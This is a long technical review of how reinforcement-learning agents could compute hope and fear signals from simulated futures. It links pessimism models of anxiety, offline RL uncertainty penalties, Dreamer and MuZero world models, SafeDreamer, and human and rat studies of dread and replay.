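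*Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation* (Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw, 2020) used this rule to explain anxiety. It starts from the observation that a danger one can avoid later poses little threat now. Cars endanger pedestrians, but someone who reliably follows the traffic signals gains almost no protection by staying at home. In optimal planning, this follows from taking the max over actions. A future reward raises the value of earlier states because the agent will choose to collect it, but an avoidable harm doesn't lower their value because the agent will choose to avoid it.

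A small example shows what happens when the agent doubts itself. Suppose a corridor leads the delivery robot toward an open lift shaft. At each step, it can turn off safely for a reward of 0 or continue, and falling into the shaft costs 10. Ignoring discounting, the mixed value of each position is:

| | 1 step from the shaft | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **w = 1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **w = 0.8** | −2 | −0.4 | −0.08 |
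| **w = 0.5** | −5 | −2.5 | −1.25 |
| **w = 0** | −10 | −10 | −10 |

One step from the shaft, an agent with w = 0.5 averages the values of the safe turn and the fall, which gives −5. Two steps away, it averages the value of the safe turn and that −5, and so on. The world has not become more dangerous. The agent expects to make mistakes, but it never falls because Zorowitz and colleagues assume that it takes the best-looking action at every step.

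The demonstration used an open grid with one terminal state worth +10, another worth −10, and a discount of 0.95. With w = 1, every state except the harmful one had a positive value, even those right beside it. With w = 0.5, negative values spread from the harmful state, and with w = 0 they spread further and the agent took a more roundabout path. Lowering w produces an exaggerated sense of threat, fear of harmless places, and early avoidance, all of which are common in anxiety disorders.

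Simulated fear is closely related to this mixture. Suppose that at each step the robot in the corridor has a 10% chance of exploring and failing to turn off. Its stored value, which assumes the best actions, is 0, and its fear of the shaft is −1, −0.1 and −0.01 from one, two and three steps away. Gaskett's rule with w = 0.9 gives the same three numbers. In this example, then, simulated fear is pessimism about later choices, set to the agent's true error rate. The two do not match exactly in general, because Gaskett's rule puts all the pessimistic weight on the single worst action, while a randomly exploring agent spreads its mistakes over all the actions.

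This suggests a fault a designer could introduce by accident. If a robot explores during training but not in use, and still computes its fear from the training policy, it will fear mistakes it no longer makes. Its fear signal would then resemble the anxious agent's false belief.

### Balloons, predators and people

Zorowitz and colleagues compared their model with several experiments on anxious people. In the balloon task, more anxious people tend to pump less and cash out earlier. The simulated agents had up to 20 pumps, each worth one point, and the balloon was likely to burst around the 16th pump in one version and the 8th in another. Agents with w = 0.6 cashed out earlier than those with w = 1, and agents with w = 0.2 cashed out earliest.

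To see why, suppose that a simplified balloon always survives eight pumps and always bursts on the ninth, which loses everything. An agent with w = 1 stops after eight. An agent with w = 0.6 that has seven points knows that the next pump is safe, but it might fail to stop at eight. It therefore values having eight points at only 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 0 = 4.8 and cashes out at seven. The same calculation makes an agent with w = 0.2 stop at four.

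The balloon task cannot distinguish this explanation from risk aversion, since CVaR also makes players stop early, but a predator task can. In a 2019 study by Fung, Daw and others, participants collected points while a virtual predator approached, and they lost their earnings if it caught them. People with higher trait anxiety fled earlier from slow predators but not from fast ones. Gaskett's rule predicts this difference. A slow predator leaves time for later decisions, which an anxious person may expect to get wrong, while a fast one attacks at once. A person who only disliked bad outcomes, or overestimated the chance of an attack, should also flee earlier from fast predators. This seems to be the best evidence for the model, although fast predators may also leave less room for people's escape times to differ.

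In a third task, participants collected tokens beside a sleeping predator that might wake and take them all. People slowed down as they had more to lose, and more anxious people slowed down more. In simulations with waking risks of 10% and 15% per token, the advantage of collecting another token shrank as the potential loss grew, and it shrank faster for pessimistic agents. Predicting reaction times from these values required the added assumption that people act more slowly when an action is only slightly better than its alternative.

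The model also offers a new explanation for a planning error. People often reject a sequence of moves that starts with a large loss, such as 70 points, even when later gains would make it the best choice. An earlier explanation is that they stop thinking about a sequence when they reach the loss. Zorowitz and colleagues suggest that pessimistic people do consider the later gains but expect to miss them. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by varying what follows the loss. If people stop thinking at the loss, larger later gains should not change their choices.

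Pessimism is also predicted to weaken people's preference for having a choice. Given two routes to the same 50–50 gamble between +1 and −1, people tend to prefer the route that lets them pick between two identical options. In simulations with 1,000 agents at each level of pessimism, this preference weakened as pessimism increased (lower w). The researchers left testing this in anxious people to future work.

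All these simulations reproduce the direction of a result, but Zorowitz and colleagues did not fit w to individual participants' choices. They also say that pessimism about how the world responds, or about which state one is in, could produce similar symptoms. A therapist would treat a patient who doubts their own competence differently from one who thinks the world is unpredictable. Of the tasks above, only the predator task seems to support doubt about one's own choices as the explanation.

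In a second grid, with w = 0.6, learning under this rule gradually spread negative values until the agent expected no reward anywhere and stopped acting. The researchers compare this to the way anxiety often precedes depression. They add that correcting the agent's belief about later choices would not immediately remove the fear, because the agent would have to relearn many stored values. Rollouts could respond faster, since the next batch would use the corrected belief. But the researchers also suggest that anxious people may give bad futures too much weight when simulating them, in which case simulation would maintain the fear.

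### Penalties for not knowing

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of records, such as a robot's logs, and cannot try new actions. Its model is unreliable where the records are sparse, and a policy trained inside the model may exploit the errors.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, discourage this by reducing the reward wherever the model is unsure:

penalized reward = r(s,a) − λ × u(s,a)

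Here u(s,a) estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, the policy's return in the real world will be at least as high as its penalized return in simulation. The λ that guarantees this can be large. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, no state can have a value above 10, and the proof uses λ = 0.9 × 10 = 9. An error of 0.1 then reduces the reward by 0.9, almost as much as the largest possible reward. In practice, nobody knows the true error, so Yu and colleagues estimate it from the variance that their learned models predict, and the guarantee no longer holds. Their method still did better than earlier ones on a standard set of offline tasks and on two tasks that required behaviour outside the records.

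In *MOReL* (2020), any unknown combination of state and action sends the agent to an extra state called HALT, which it cannot leave, and gives a reward of −κ. Known combinations keep their normal rewards. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the designer identifies unknown combinations by training several models on the same records and checking whether their predictions differ by more than a threshold.

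Suppose a robot's usual route is worth 5, and its model predicts 8 for a shortcut with two poorly recorded steps, each with an uncertainty of 1. With λ = 1, the penalty lowers the shortcut's value to 6, and the robot takes it. With λ = 2, the value falls to 4, and the robot keeps to its usual route. Under the HALT rule, with a threshold below 1 and a large κ, the robot would refuse the shortcut even if the model predicted 50. Yu and colleagues see a possible advantage in their softer penalty because it lets an agent take a few risky steps and return to familiar ground.

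Later methods develop both ideas. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies the reward penalty to simulated experience for real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a rollout when it enters an unreliable region, with no further reward. This deters an agent only if it could have earned more than zero by continuing, so the arbitrary zero point of the reward scale matters here too. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) samples many plausible models and values actions using only the most pessimistic few. If that number stays fixed, sampling more models can make the agent more pessimistic but never less.

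Pessimism has drawbacks even without exploration. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) explains that pessimism reduces overestimates but increases underestimates. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the records contain it.

### Should fear cover what the model does not know?

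Simulated fear and these penalties respond to nearly opposite things. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty typically targets uncertainty caused by a lack of data, not randomness in the world. A lift that jammed on 2,000 of 10,000 recorded trips would produce a fear of −2.4 and almost no penalty. A lift that worked on its only two recorded trips would produce a large penalty but no fear, because simple counting would put its chance of success at 100%.

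The second lift is a serious gap in a warning signal. One way to close it is to compute fear from the highest risk that the data leave plausible. Suppose a route has always been safe, an accident there would cost 10, and V is 0. Taking "plausible" to mean a risk that would produce such a clean record at least 5% of the time, the two signals are:

| Safe trips so far | Fear from the best guess | Highest plausible risk | Fear from that risk |
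|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% | −2.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 3% | −0.3 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% | −0.03 |

The cautious signal fades as evidence accumulates, which is sensible. But when danger is rare, most of its alarms would be false. If the robot has made ten safe trips on each of 100 new routes, and only one route is dangerous, it will show the same strong fear on all 100. The designer must also supply the penalty of 10 for an accident, since the robot has never had one to learn from.

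The choice of method affects the number of false alarms. If a model is unsure whether a corridor ends at a red door or a blue one, MOPO penalizes the corridor even if both doors are equally safe. Its derivation shows that a model error matters only if it changes the value of what comes next, but the agent does not know the true values, so MOPO penalizes uncertainty about the next state in general. Fear computed from the worst plausible model would be zero here if the agent's stored values for the two doors were correct. This makes it the better basis for a warning, provided that the designer also limits how many things can go wrong at once, as the shared budget of Chow and colleagues does.

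Pessimism does more harm when it controls behaviour. Suppose each safe trip on the new route earns 1. The trip is worth taking if the risk is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. A robot that acts on the highest plausible risk would need evidence of 32 safe trips before making one, so it will never start if it has to collect that evidence itself. Mahajan and Seymour cite proofs of similar trade-offs, in which stricter safety constraints slow reward learning and greater risk sensitivity requires more experience.

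An offline agent cannot explore during training, so penalizing uncertainty does not reduce the data it collects. An agent that is still collecting data has reason to seek out unfamiliar actions instead. Robust planning can still leave room for learning, however. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions always leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but the agent does not know which. If it always picks at random, it reaches the good state half the time. If it picks at random only once and uses the result to identify the better action, it can reach the good state on every later round, whichever action that is.

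Another solution is to have a human provide the evidence. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an idealized agent that maximizes its expected reward under the worst of a set of world models, where a larger set makes it more pessimistic. At each step, it can act or defer to a human mentor. A post of the same title says that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act, and that it is unclear how useful an agent pessimistic enough to be safe would be. The results also assume that the true environment is among the models the agent can consider, so the agent would not account for a danger that none of them includes. *Learning to Be Cautious* aims to have agents learn for themselves when a new situation calls for caution, since designers cannot anticipate every situation.

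The 2016 agent's fear does not affect its choices, so making the signal more pessimistic would not reduce what it learns. It would, however, give people more false alarms to respond to. It would help them to see the fear from the best-guess model and the extra fear from the worst plausible model as separate numbers. For the familiar lift with its 2,000 jams, nearly all the fear would be in the first number, and a supervisor should repair the lift or choose another route. For the lift with two recorded trips, all the fear would be in the second number, and the supervisor should first find out whether the lift is safe.

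## Can hope and fear be read from the neural world models of today?

The 2016 agent's tables of states would not work for a robot that sees through a camera, so most model-based agents now use neural networks. The networks compress each image into a latent state, a list of numbers with no meaning assigned in advance, and predict how the list will change after each action.

Agents with neural world models already simulate futures and compute TD errors on them, which provides much of what hope and fear require. But Dreamer, one of the best-known designs, does not simulate futures when choosing an action, and the standard version of MuZero cannot represent chance.

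### Dreamer simulates while it trains

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner et al., 2023) describes DreamerV3, which learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. An encoder turns each image into a latent state, and a sequence model keeps a summary of what has happened so far. The world model uses this summary to predict probabilities for the next latent state and samples from them, so one starting point can lead to many futures. Other networks predict the reward and whether the episode continues. A decoder turns latent states back into images, which forces the latent states to retain what the images showed.

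Two more networks, the actor and the critic, store the policy and the values. They learn from rollouts of up to 16 steps that start from remembered situations. Researchers call these rollouts imagination. In them, the actor picks the actions, and the world model predicts the latent states and rewards. Training makes a chosen action more likely if the TD error of what follows is positive and less likely if it is negative.

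DreamerV3 uses these TD errors only to adjust the actor. The agent chooses actions by sampling from the actor "without lookahead planning", much as a Dyna agent looks up its Q-values. A Dreamer robot in front of a lift therefore doesn't simulate a particular jam when it chooses what to do.

The DreamerV3 critic predicts a distribution of returns, but the agent uses only its average. A designer could therefore read a stored fear from the distribution's lower tail without running any rollouts.

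The next version, Dreamer 4, learned to play the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recordings. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) reports that it collected diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long episodes without practising in the real game. Its actor learns only from the sign of each TD error, so an imagined disaster counts no more than a slight disappointment. The researchers also avoided training the world model's predictions on recordings selected for success, because this would have made its futures too optimistic, and the same bias could affect a fear signal.

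A designer can add rollouts at decision time. *Dream-MPC* (2026) does this for Dreamer by simulating what the actor would do, making several slightly altered copies of that action sequence and improving them before the agent acts. These altered sequences help find a good action, but they don't represent what the agent would normally do. A fear signal would need separate rollouts that follow the actual policy, and many of them from the same situation. Dreamer usually simulates one future from each starting point. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) explores many latent states in parallel and keeps separate hypotheses for mutually exclusive futures.

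### MuZero searches before acting but leaves out chance

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which runs a tree search before choosing an action. It used 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari games. At each simulated step, its model predicts the reward, the value of the new latent state and the probability of each next action. The model does not predict images, and its latent states need not contain enough information to reconstruct them.

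Standard MuZero predicts one next state for each action. In the delivery robot's original lift example, with its 20% risk of a jam, the model must represent success and failure as a single state, whose value is the average, 7. The robot's current value is also 7, so the TD error is zero and there is neither hope nor fear. Broekens explicitly requires a model that can represent uncertainty, which rules out standard MuZero in a case like this.

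The model can be more misleading if the robot acts again after the outcome. Suppose the robot presses the button for its floor whenever the lift works and the alarm whenever it jams. In its records, the floor button is always followed by a reward of 10 and the alarm by −5. A model without chance would predict a certain reward of 10 for entering and pressing the floor button, even though pressing it can't prevent a jam. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) analyses this bias, but also found that MuZero performed surprisingly well in random environments, partly because the learned policy can steer the search away from misleading branches.

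Fear computed from this faulty model could still have the right strength. If the model predicts that the robot will press the floor button 80% of the time and the alarm 20% of the time, hope is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and fear is 0.2 × −12 = −2.4, the same as with a correct model. But the robot would identify the event it fears as pressing the alarm, rather than as the jam.

Schrittwieser (2022), in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, explains that Stochastic MuZero adds chance to the model by splitting each transition in two. The action leads to an "afterstate", such as a backgammon board after a player has moved but before the next roll of the dice. The model then draws one of several chance outcomes, each with a learned probability. In backgammon it learned 21 outcomes, one for each distinct roll of two dice, and in Go, which has no element of chance, it learned only one.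 Ozair, Li and colleagues (2021) had taken a similar approach in *Vector Quantized Models for Planning*, with a tree search over actions and discrete chance outcomes.

Stochastic MuZero is the neural design closest to the 2016 agent because it uses explicit probabilities. It also has the same problem with split disasters, where the probability of one bad event is divided among several outcomes. Suppose a backgammon player loses a piece on any roll that includes a six. The total probability is 11 in 36, or 31%, but the most likely single roll that includes a six has a probability of only 2 in 36, or 5.6%. A formula that considers each resulting board separately would greatly understate the fear.

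| Agent | Simulates before acting | Represents chance | Can decode images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | No | Yes, by random draws | Yes |
| Dreamer with added rollouts | Yes | Yes, by random draws | Yes |
| Standard MuZero | Yes | No | No |
| Stochastic MuZero | Yes | Yes, with explicit probabilities | No |

MuZero's model is also least reliable for behaviour missing from its training data. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared the model's predictions with the true results in three deterministic games. The errors grew as the policy being evaluated differed more from the one that had collected the training data. This matters more for fear of a rare exploratory mistake than for fear of what the agent usually does.

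### Why exact states no longer work

In a continuous space, the probability of reaching any exact point is zero. A model can give a probability density instead, but the density's value depends on the units. If a robot's position along a corridor has a density of 2 per metre, the same density is 0.02 per centimetre. If fear were calculated by multiplying the TD error by the density, switching from metres to centimetres would make the fear 100 times weaker.

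Dreamer's latent states can consist of discrete variables, but exact probabilities are not much more useful there. DreamerV3 mixes a 1% uniform distribution into the prediction for every variable so that no prediction can be completely certain. If a latent state has 32 variables with 32 possible values each, the most likely next state has a probability of at most about 0.99³² ≈ 73%, and the most likely 15-step path has a probability below 1%. Multiplying that path's probability by the TD error would give a tiny number even if nearly every path led to the same accident. The full state also includes the running summary of the past, so two rollouts will almost never end in exactly the same state.

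### A recipe for reading hope and fear

A designer could instead estimate hope and fear from a large sample of rollouts. Nobody seems to have published this for a neural world model, so the following recipe is an untested construction from known parts:

1. **Sample rollouts.** Encode the current situation and simulate perhaps 1,000 futures from it, drawing the actions from the policy the agent will actually use.
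2. **Compute the TD error of each.** Add the discounted rewards and the discounted value of the final state, then subtract the value of the current state. If a rollout reaches the end of the task, stop there and add no final value.
3. **Average the tails.** The average of the worst 5% of TD errors is fear, and the average of the best 5% is hope.
4. **Group similar bad endings.** Cluster the rollouts in the worst tail by their latent states or decoded images, and count how often each kind of ending occurred in the whole sample.
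5. **Decode an example.** Turn a typical rollout from the most harmful group into images, so that a person can see what the agent fears.

Suppose the delivery robot has a stored value of 8.4, and its 1,000 rollouts end as follows:

| Ending | Rollouts | Return | TD error | Share of the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 940 | 10 | +1.6 | +1.50 |
| Lift jams | 40 | −5 | −13.4 | −0.54 |
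| Fall on the stairs | 20 | −40 | −48.4 | −0.97 |

The worst 5% contains all 20 falls and 30 of the 40 jams, so fear is (20 × −48.4 + 30 × −13.4) / 50 = −27.4. Hope is 1.6. The robot would show a fall, because falls contribute the most harm even though jams are twice as common. If each fall ended in a slightly different state, the product in the 2016 formula would be only 0.001 × −48.4 = −0.05 for any one fall. Grouping the falls together gives −0.97.

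The tail average doesn't depend on how the rollouts are clustered, so poor clusters would make the explanation of the fear worse without changing the fear's strength. As with the original formula, fear would still be zero for a harm already fully included in the critic's value estimate, so a display should also include the average return of the worst rollouts.

The critic may also share the world model's mistakes. Suppose the lift really jams 20% of the time but the model's estimate is 5%. A critic trained only on the model's simulations learns a value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 = 9.25 instead of 7. The product for a jam is then −0.71 instead of −2.4, but the simulated TD errors still average zero, so their average doesn't reveal the mistake. If the critic had instead learned the correct value of 7 from real experience, the simulated TD errors would average +2.25, which would reveal the mismatch.

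Dreamer 4's critic learns only inside the world model. DreamerV3's critic also learns from recorded rewards, but gives them less weight than imagined ones. The critic's accuracy matters a great deal because the rollouts are short. With DreamerV3's discount of 0.997 and a steady stream of rewards, the first 16 steps account for less than 5% of the total value, and the critic has to estimate the rest. A designer could train a second critic on real experience alone and check whether the two agree. An agent can perform well even when its world model is unsound, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes such agents.

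Similar caution applies to decoded images. People who played inside Dreamer 4's world model completed 14 of 16 tasks, but items in their inventory sometimes became unclear or changed. A decoded image of an accident could therefore contain details unrelated to the agent's low prediction.

MuZero's latent states may not contain enough information to decode. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) explains that such models discard anything they do not need to reproduce the best value. If a jam and a fall were equally bad and called for the same response, the model could treat them as the same event. Even the Dreamer family includes a version, *MuDreamer* (2024), that does not reconstruct images.

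The recipe could also be slow. Dreamer 4 generates about 21 frames per second on one high-end graphics processor. At that speed, generating 1,000 rollouts of 16 frames one after another would take almost 13 minutes, and each rollout would cover only 0.8 seconds of the game. Smaller models and parallel computation would help, but a robot would probably have to use far fewer rollouts and might therefore miss rare events.

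### Systems that already predict harm

Some agents already compute a danger signal from imagined futures, though their designers do not call it fear. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) extends DreamerV3 with a network that predicts cost, a signal for harmful events such as collisions that is separate from reward, and a second critic that estimates total future cost.

One version simulates many action sequences before each decision. It scales up the predicted cost of each sequence to the length of a whole episode, so a cost of 0.3 over 15 steps becomes 20 over 1,000 steps. Sequences whose scaled cost is below a chosen limit count as safe. If enough sequences are safe, the agent favours the safe ones with the highest predicted reward. Otherwise, it favours the sequences with the lowest predicted cost. It then samples new sequences similar to those it favoured and repeats the process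 before acting.

Another version uses imagined costs only in training. It subtracts a penalty for cost from the reward and increases the penalty while costs exceed the limit. The trained policy then acts without simulating futures. This version produced the main safety result, with 94.3% lower costs than LAMBDA, an earlier safe agent based on the first Dreamer, at a similar reward across five camera-based navigation tasks.

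In one task with moving obstacles, simulating before acting earned more reward than using the stored policy. Huang and colleagues suggest this was because simulation could predict changes as they happened. In another task, the stored policy learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in a box and push it quickly, a strategy the online search had difficulty finding. Even with an exact simulator, a third agent struggled to stay safe among the moving obstacles because it had no cost critic, a stored estimate of later danger, and so could not account for harm beyond its short planning horizon.

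SafeDreamer's predicted cost avoids one flaw of simulated fear because it does not subtract what the agent already expects, so a certain collision counts in full. But it averages over outcomes, so a 1% chance of a cost of 100 counts the same as a certain cost of 1. The designer must also define the harm in advance. SafeDreamer reports that the image reconstruction loss and the size of the latent state strongly affected how far the agent could reduce costs, which is a reason to prefer decodable models even if nobody looks at the images.

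Later systems also estimate task reward and safety cost separately. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) adds predictors of cost and of the probability of being safe to a DreamerV3 model for driving. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot policies inside a model that predicts video. Both use imagined futures to train a policy, so a supervisor who wanted live warnings would still have to run the predictors while the policy is running.

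### Language-model agents with a simulator

An agent may also fail to benefit from a good simulator. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) gave nine vision-language models the option of simulating an action before taking it. The models had to cross a frozen lake without falling in, navigate a building, move objects with a robot arm, and push boxes to their targets. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so inaccurate predictions could not have caused poor results.

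| Model | Cases in which it used the simulator | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

Overall, six of the nine models did worse with access to the simulator, two did slightly better and one did not change. Access clearly helped in some cases, such as the frozen lake, the task closest to anticipating a danger, where GPT-5's success rate rose from 77% to 89%. But requiring models to simulate before acting produced worse average results than giving them no simulator. Models often simulated repeatedly without making progress, or used a simulation to confirm a plan instead of comparing alternatives. Success was lower when models called the simulator more often, although this may partly be because they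 called it more when they were already confused.

All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Still, the results show that having an accurate forecast is different from knowing what to do with it. Qian and colleagues recommend training agents to decide when to simulate and to test several possibilities. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system, FutureX, that starts its world model only when a scene is complex enough to need it. A fear signal could serve a similar purpose if a stored estimate of danger, which takes little compute, triggered the rollouts, which need more.

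### A "model-free" agent may contain a model

These agents all have a separate world model or simulator. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) distinguishes such explicit models from implicit ones, which spread predictive knowledge through a network and have no separate part that generates futures. If a model-free agent has an implicit model, a researcher might be able to recover it and use it to simulate hope and fear.

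Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that this is possible for sufficiently general agents. They consider agents that receive a goal with up to n stages, such as reaching several places in order. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then reveal the probability P of any transition with an error of at most

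√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by offering the agent two incompatible ways to succeed and observing which it pursues. For example, someone could ask the robot to ride the lift 100 times and predict, with its first move, whether the lift will jam more than k times. If the robot switches from "yes" to "no" when k reaches about 20, its policy encodes that the lift jams about 20% of the time.

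With n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 6 percentage points for a 20% risk and at most 1.5 points for a 1% risk. The second bound is larger than the risk itself, so an agent could be general in this sense without having learned that a rare accident can happen. The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the full state and that every state can be reached from every other. The second assumption excludes fatal accidents, because the agent cannot return to earlier states after one.

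In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed some goals completely. The models' average error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. But an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its action does not need a world model, and the theorem does not cover an agent trained for a single task, such as an ordinary Q-learner.

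"Model-free" therefore describes how designers build and train an agent, which may still have learned what follows from its actions. If we also assume that the agent acts almost optimally by its own beliefs, the same method recovers those beliefs, even if they are wrong. This version is the relevant one for fear, which depends on what an agent expects. A researcher could run rollouts with the recovered probabilities, but would have to supply the rewards and values separately. The resulting fear would come from the researcher's simulation, because the theorem doesn't prove that the agent itself uses the information in its policy to simulate anything.

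## Do these signals match hope and fear in people and animals?

Broekens's 2018 theory goes further than the robot experiments by treating every emotion in people and animals as the manifestation of a TD error, with hope and fear coming from imagined futures. Experiments on rats and people provide fair evidence that simulation plays a part in avoiding danger, but much less evidence for the formula for the strength of fear, which gives zero when harm is certain.

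### Fear as an imagined setback

In Broekens's account, a creature can feel fear only if it can feel distress, can look ahead, and has a negative TD error when it does. The mother at the ravine meets all three conditions, and the imagined loss of her son registers like a real one even though she knows it has not happened. Her son, who "lives in the now", does not look ahead. Imagining the fall changes how the mother values her options, and the new values make her hold the boy firmly. Broekens treats fear as the manifestation of that change, not as the cause of her firm hold.

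This verbal theory differs from the 2016 formula, which multiplies each TD error by a probability. If the mother's grip reduces the risk of a fall to one in a million, the formula divides the fall's TD error by a million. Broekens does not mention such a weight when he explains her fear. He does use one for a hiker on a dangerous trail, whose fear fades as the estimated odds of slipping drop, but he adds that the hiker can strengthen the fear again by imagining the many ways to slip. Under the formula, extra rollouts strengthen fear only if they reveal a danger that earlier ones missed. But someone who imagines the same fall 50 times may well become more afraid without learning anything new.

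Broekens argues that the cliff experiments reproduced findings that people are more afraid when they feel less in control, when they ruminate and when the threat is close. In the experiments, less control meant a more random policy, and more rumination meant more simulated paths. The comparison seems fair for control and closeness. It is weaker for rumination, because an agent that simulates more paths is better informed, whereas a person who ruminates may go over the same few thoughts.

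The best argument for measuring outcomes against expectations is that someone who loses half of a million dollars and someone who wins a first half-million end up with the same wealth but opposite feelings. If their futures depended only on wealth, a stored value would be the same for both, but the TD error would be negative for the loser and positive for the winner. Broekens also cites a 1978 study in which lottery winners were no happier a year later. These examples concern joy and distress, so they support his account of hope and fear only indirectly.

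Broekens classifies startle, rage and disgust at a foul taste as hard-wired reactions rather than emotions proper. He also considers adults unsuitable for studying the basis of emotion because their habits, coping skills and constant imagining interfere. Both positions are defensible, but they leave fewer observations that could prove the theory wrong. He acknowledges that nobody had yet tested whether the theory reproduces the intensities of emotion that people report in experiments.

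### Do animals and people simulate danger?

Certain cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the rat is in a particular place. When the rat pauses, these cells often fire in a rapid sequence that traces a path. Neuroscientists call this replay. In 2017, Wu and colleagues let rats explore a straight track, gave them a pair of mild shocks at one end, and then let them explore again. This time the rats stopped before the shock zone and turned around. The review *The content of hippocampal "replay"* reports that replay during these pauses reliably traced the path into the shock zone just before the rat turned.

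This closely resembles a rollout of a feared future at decision time. The rats replayed a path and then avoided it, so replay seems to influence a choice without determining it. The recordings do not show whether the rats computed a TD error. The review suggests that replay may help reactivate the amygdala's representation of how good or bad the experience was, which would supply the missing value.

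The finding fits poorly with the 2016 formula, which weights each future by the probability that the animal will bring it about. If a rat turns back 98% of the time and the shock is worth −10, the formula gives a fear of only about 0.02 × −10 = −0.2 as the rat approaches the zone. The formula could still fit if the rat is deciding while it pauses, because the probability of walking on would not yet be so low. But the 2016 agent has no such deciding stage, because its rollouts play no part in its decisions.

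*Model-based aversive learning in humans is supported by preferential task state reactivation* used magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, and found a different pattern in people. When people planned how to avoid harm, they preferentially reactivated the states they went on to choose. They seem to have been simulating how to avoid the harm more than the harm itself.

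*Anxiety sensitivity and intolerance of uncertainty track distinct neurobehavioral dimensions of avoidance* links imagination to avoidance more directly. Participants imagined approaching and avoiding before they chose, and their brain activity while imagining predicted the choice. In two of the brain regions involved, activity predicted choices less accurately for people who found uncertainty harder to tolerate. One might expect it to predict their choices more accurately if simulation drives anxious avoidance.

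Behaviour also shows that people plan under threat. Tashjian, Wise and Mobbs (2022), in *Model-based prioritization for acquiring protection*, ran three preregistered studies with 600 people in total. Players chose a tree that led to one of two creatures, and the creature gave them between zero and nine shields against a dragon's flames. In a round with nine flames, two shields reduced the damage to seven. The number of shields each creature gave drifted over time, so players had to keep learning.

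The researchers estimated how much each player used the game's structure to plan, on a scale from 0 (repeating whatever had worked) to 1 (full planning). In the first study, planning for shields averaged 0.72, higher than in a matching game about rewards (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.27 to 0.34). People also planned more for shields than when they only had to avoid flames, so the chance to gain protection increased planning, rather than the threat of punishment alone. However, the flames only reduced a cash bonus, and planning is not evidence of fear.

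### A shock that is certain to come

The formula gives no fear of a harm that the agent fully expects, but people dread such harms. In 2006, Berns and colleagues scanned the brains of volunteers who were waiting for electric shocks of known strength and timing. Some volunteers disliked waiting so much that they chose a stronger shock soon over a weaker one later. Even when these "extreme dreaders" had no choice to make, activity in their pain-related brain regions rose faster during the wait than in milder dreaders.

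In *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain* (2013), Story, Vlaev and colleagues offered people choices between different numbers of shocks at delays of up to 15 minutes, and asked about hypothetical painful dental appointments months away. Delay generally made pain worse, but each further delay added less. They explain this by supposing that dread at any moment equals the discounted expectation of the pain, so dread increases until the pain arrives.

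In reinforcement-learning terms, dread of this kind behaves like a stored value. Suppose a shock worth −10 is certain to follow a wait, with γ = 0.9, and that each step of waiting costs a person a tenth of the size of V:

| Steps of waiting left | Stored value | Simulated fear | Total cost of dread over the rest of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9.0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 5 | −5.9 | 0 | 3.7 |
| 10 | −3.5 | 0 | 5.9 |
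| 20 | −1.2 | 0 | 7.9 |

The total disutility grows with the length of the wait but at a decreasing rate, as Story and colleagues found. Simulated fear is zero throughout the wait. V becomes more negative as the shock approaches, but only because of discounting, which the TD error cancels.

Hope has the same problem, because the formula gives no hope for a good outcome that is certain, while people can enjoy waiting for one. In a 1987 study, the economist George Loewenstein asked students what they would pay for a kiss from a film star of their choice, and they offered more for a guaranteed kiss in three days than for an immediate one. They would also pay more to avoid an electric shock in a year's time than an immediate one. Loewenstein attributed both results to people savouring good things and dreading bad ones while they wait.

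In 2001, Andrew Caplin and John Leahy turned this idea into a general theory in which feelings about the future are part of a person's present utility. A designer could imitate it by giving the agent a reward of −1 for every step it spends waiting for a shock. Without discounting, the agent would prefer a shock of −12 now to one of −10 after five steps, because waiting would bring the total reward to −15. But its simulated fear would still be zero, because V would already include the penalties for waiting. Anticipatory utility can therefore make the agent choose as people do without giving it a signal of dread.

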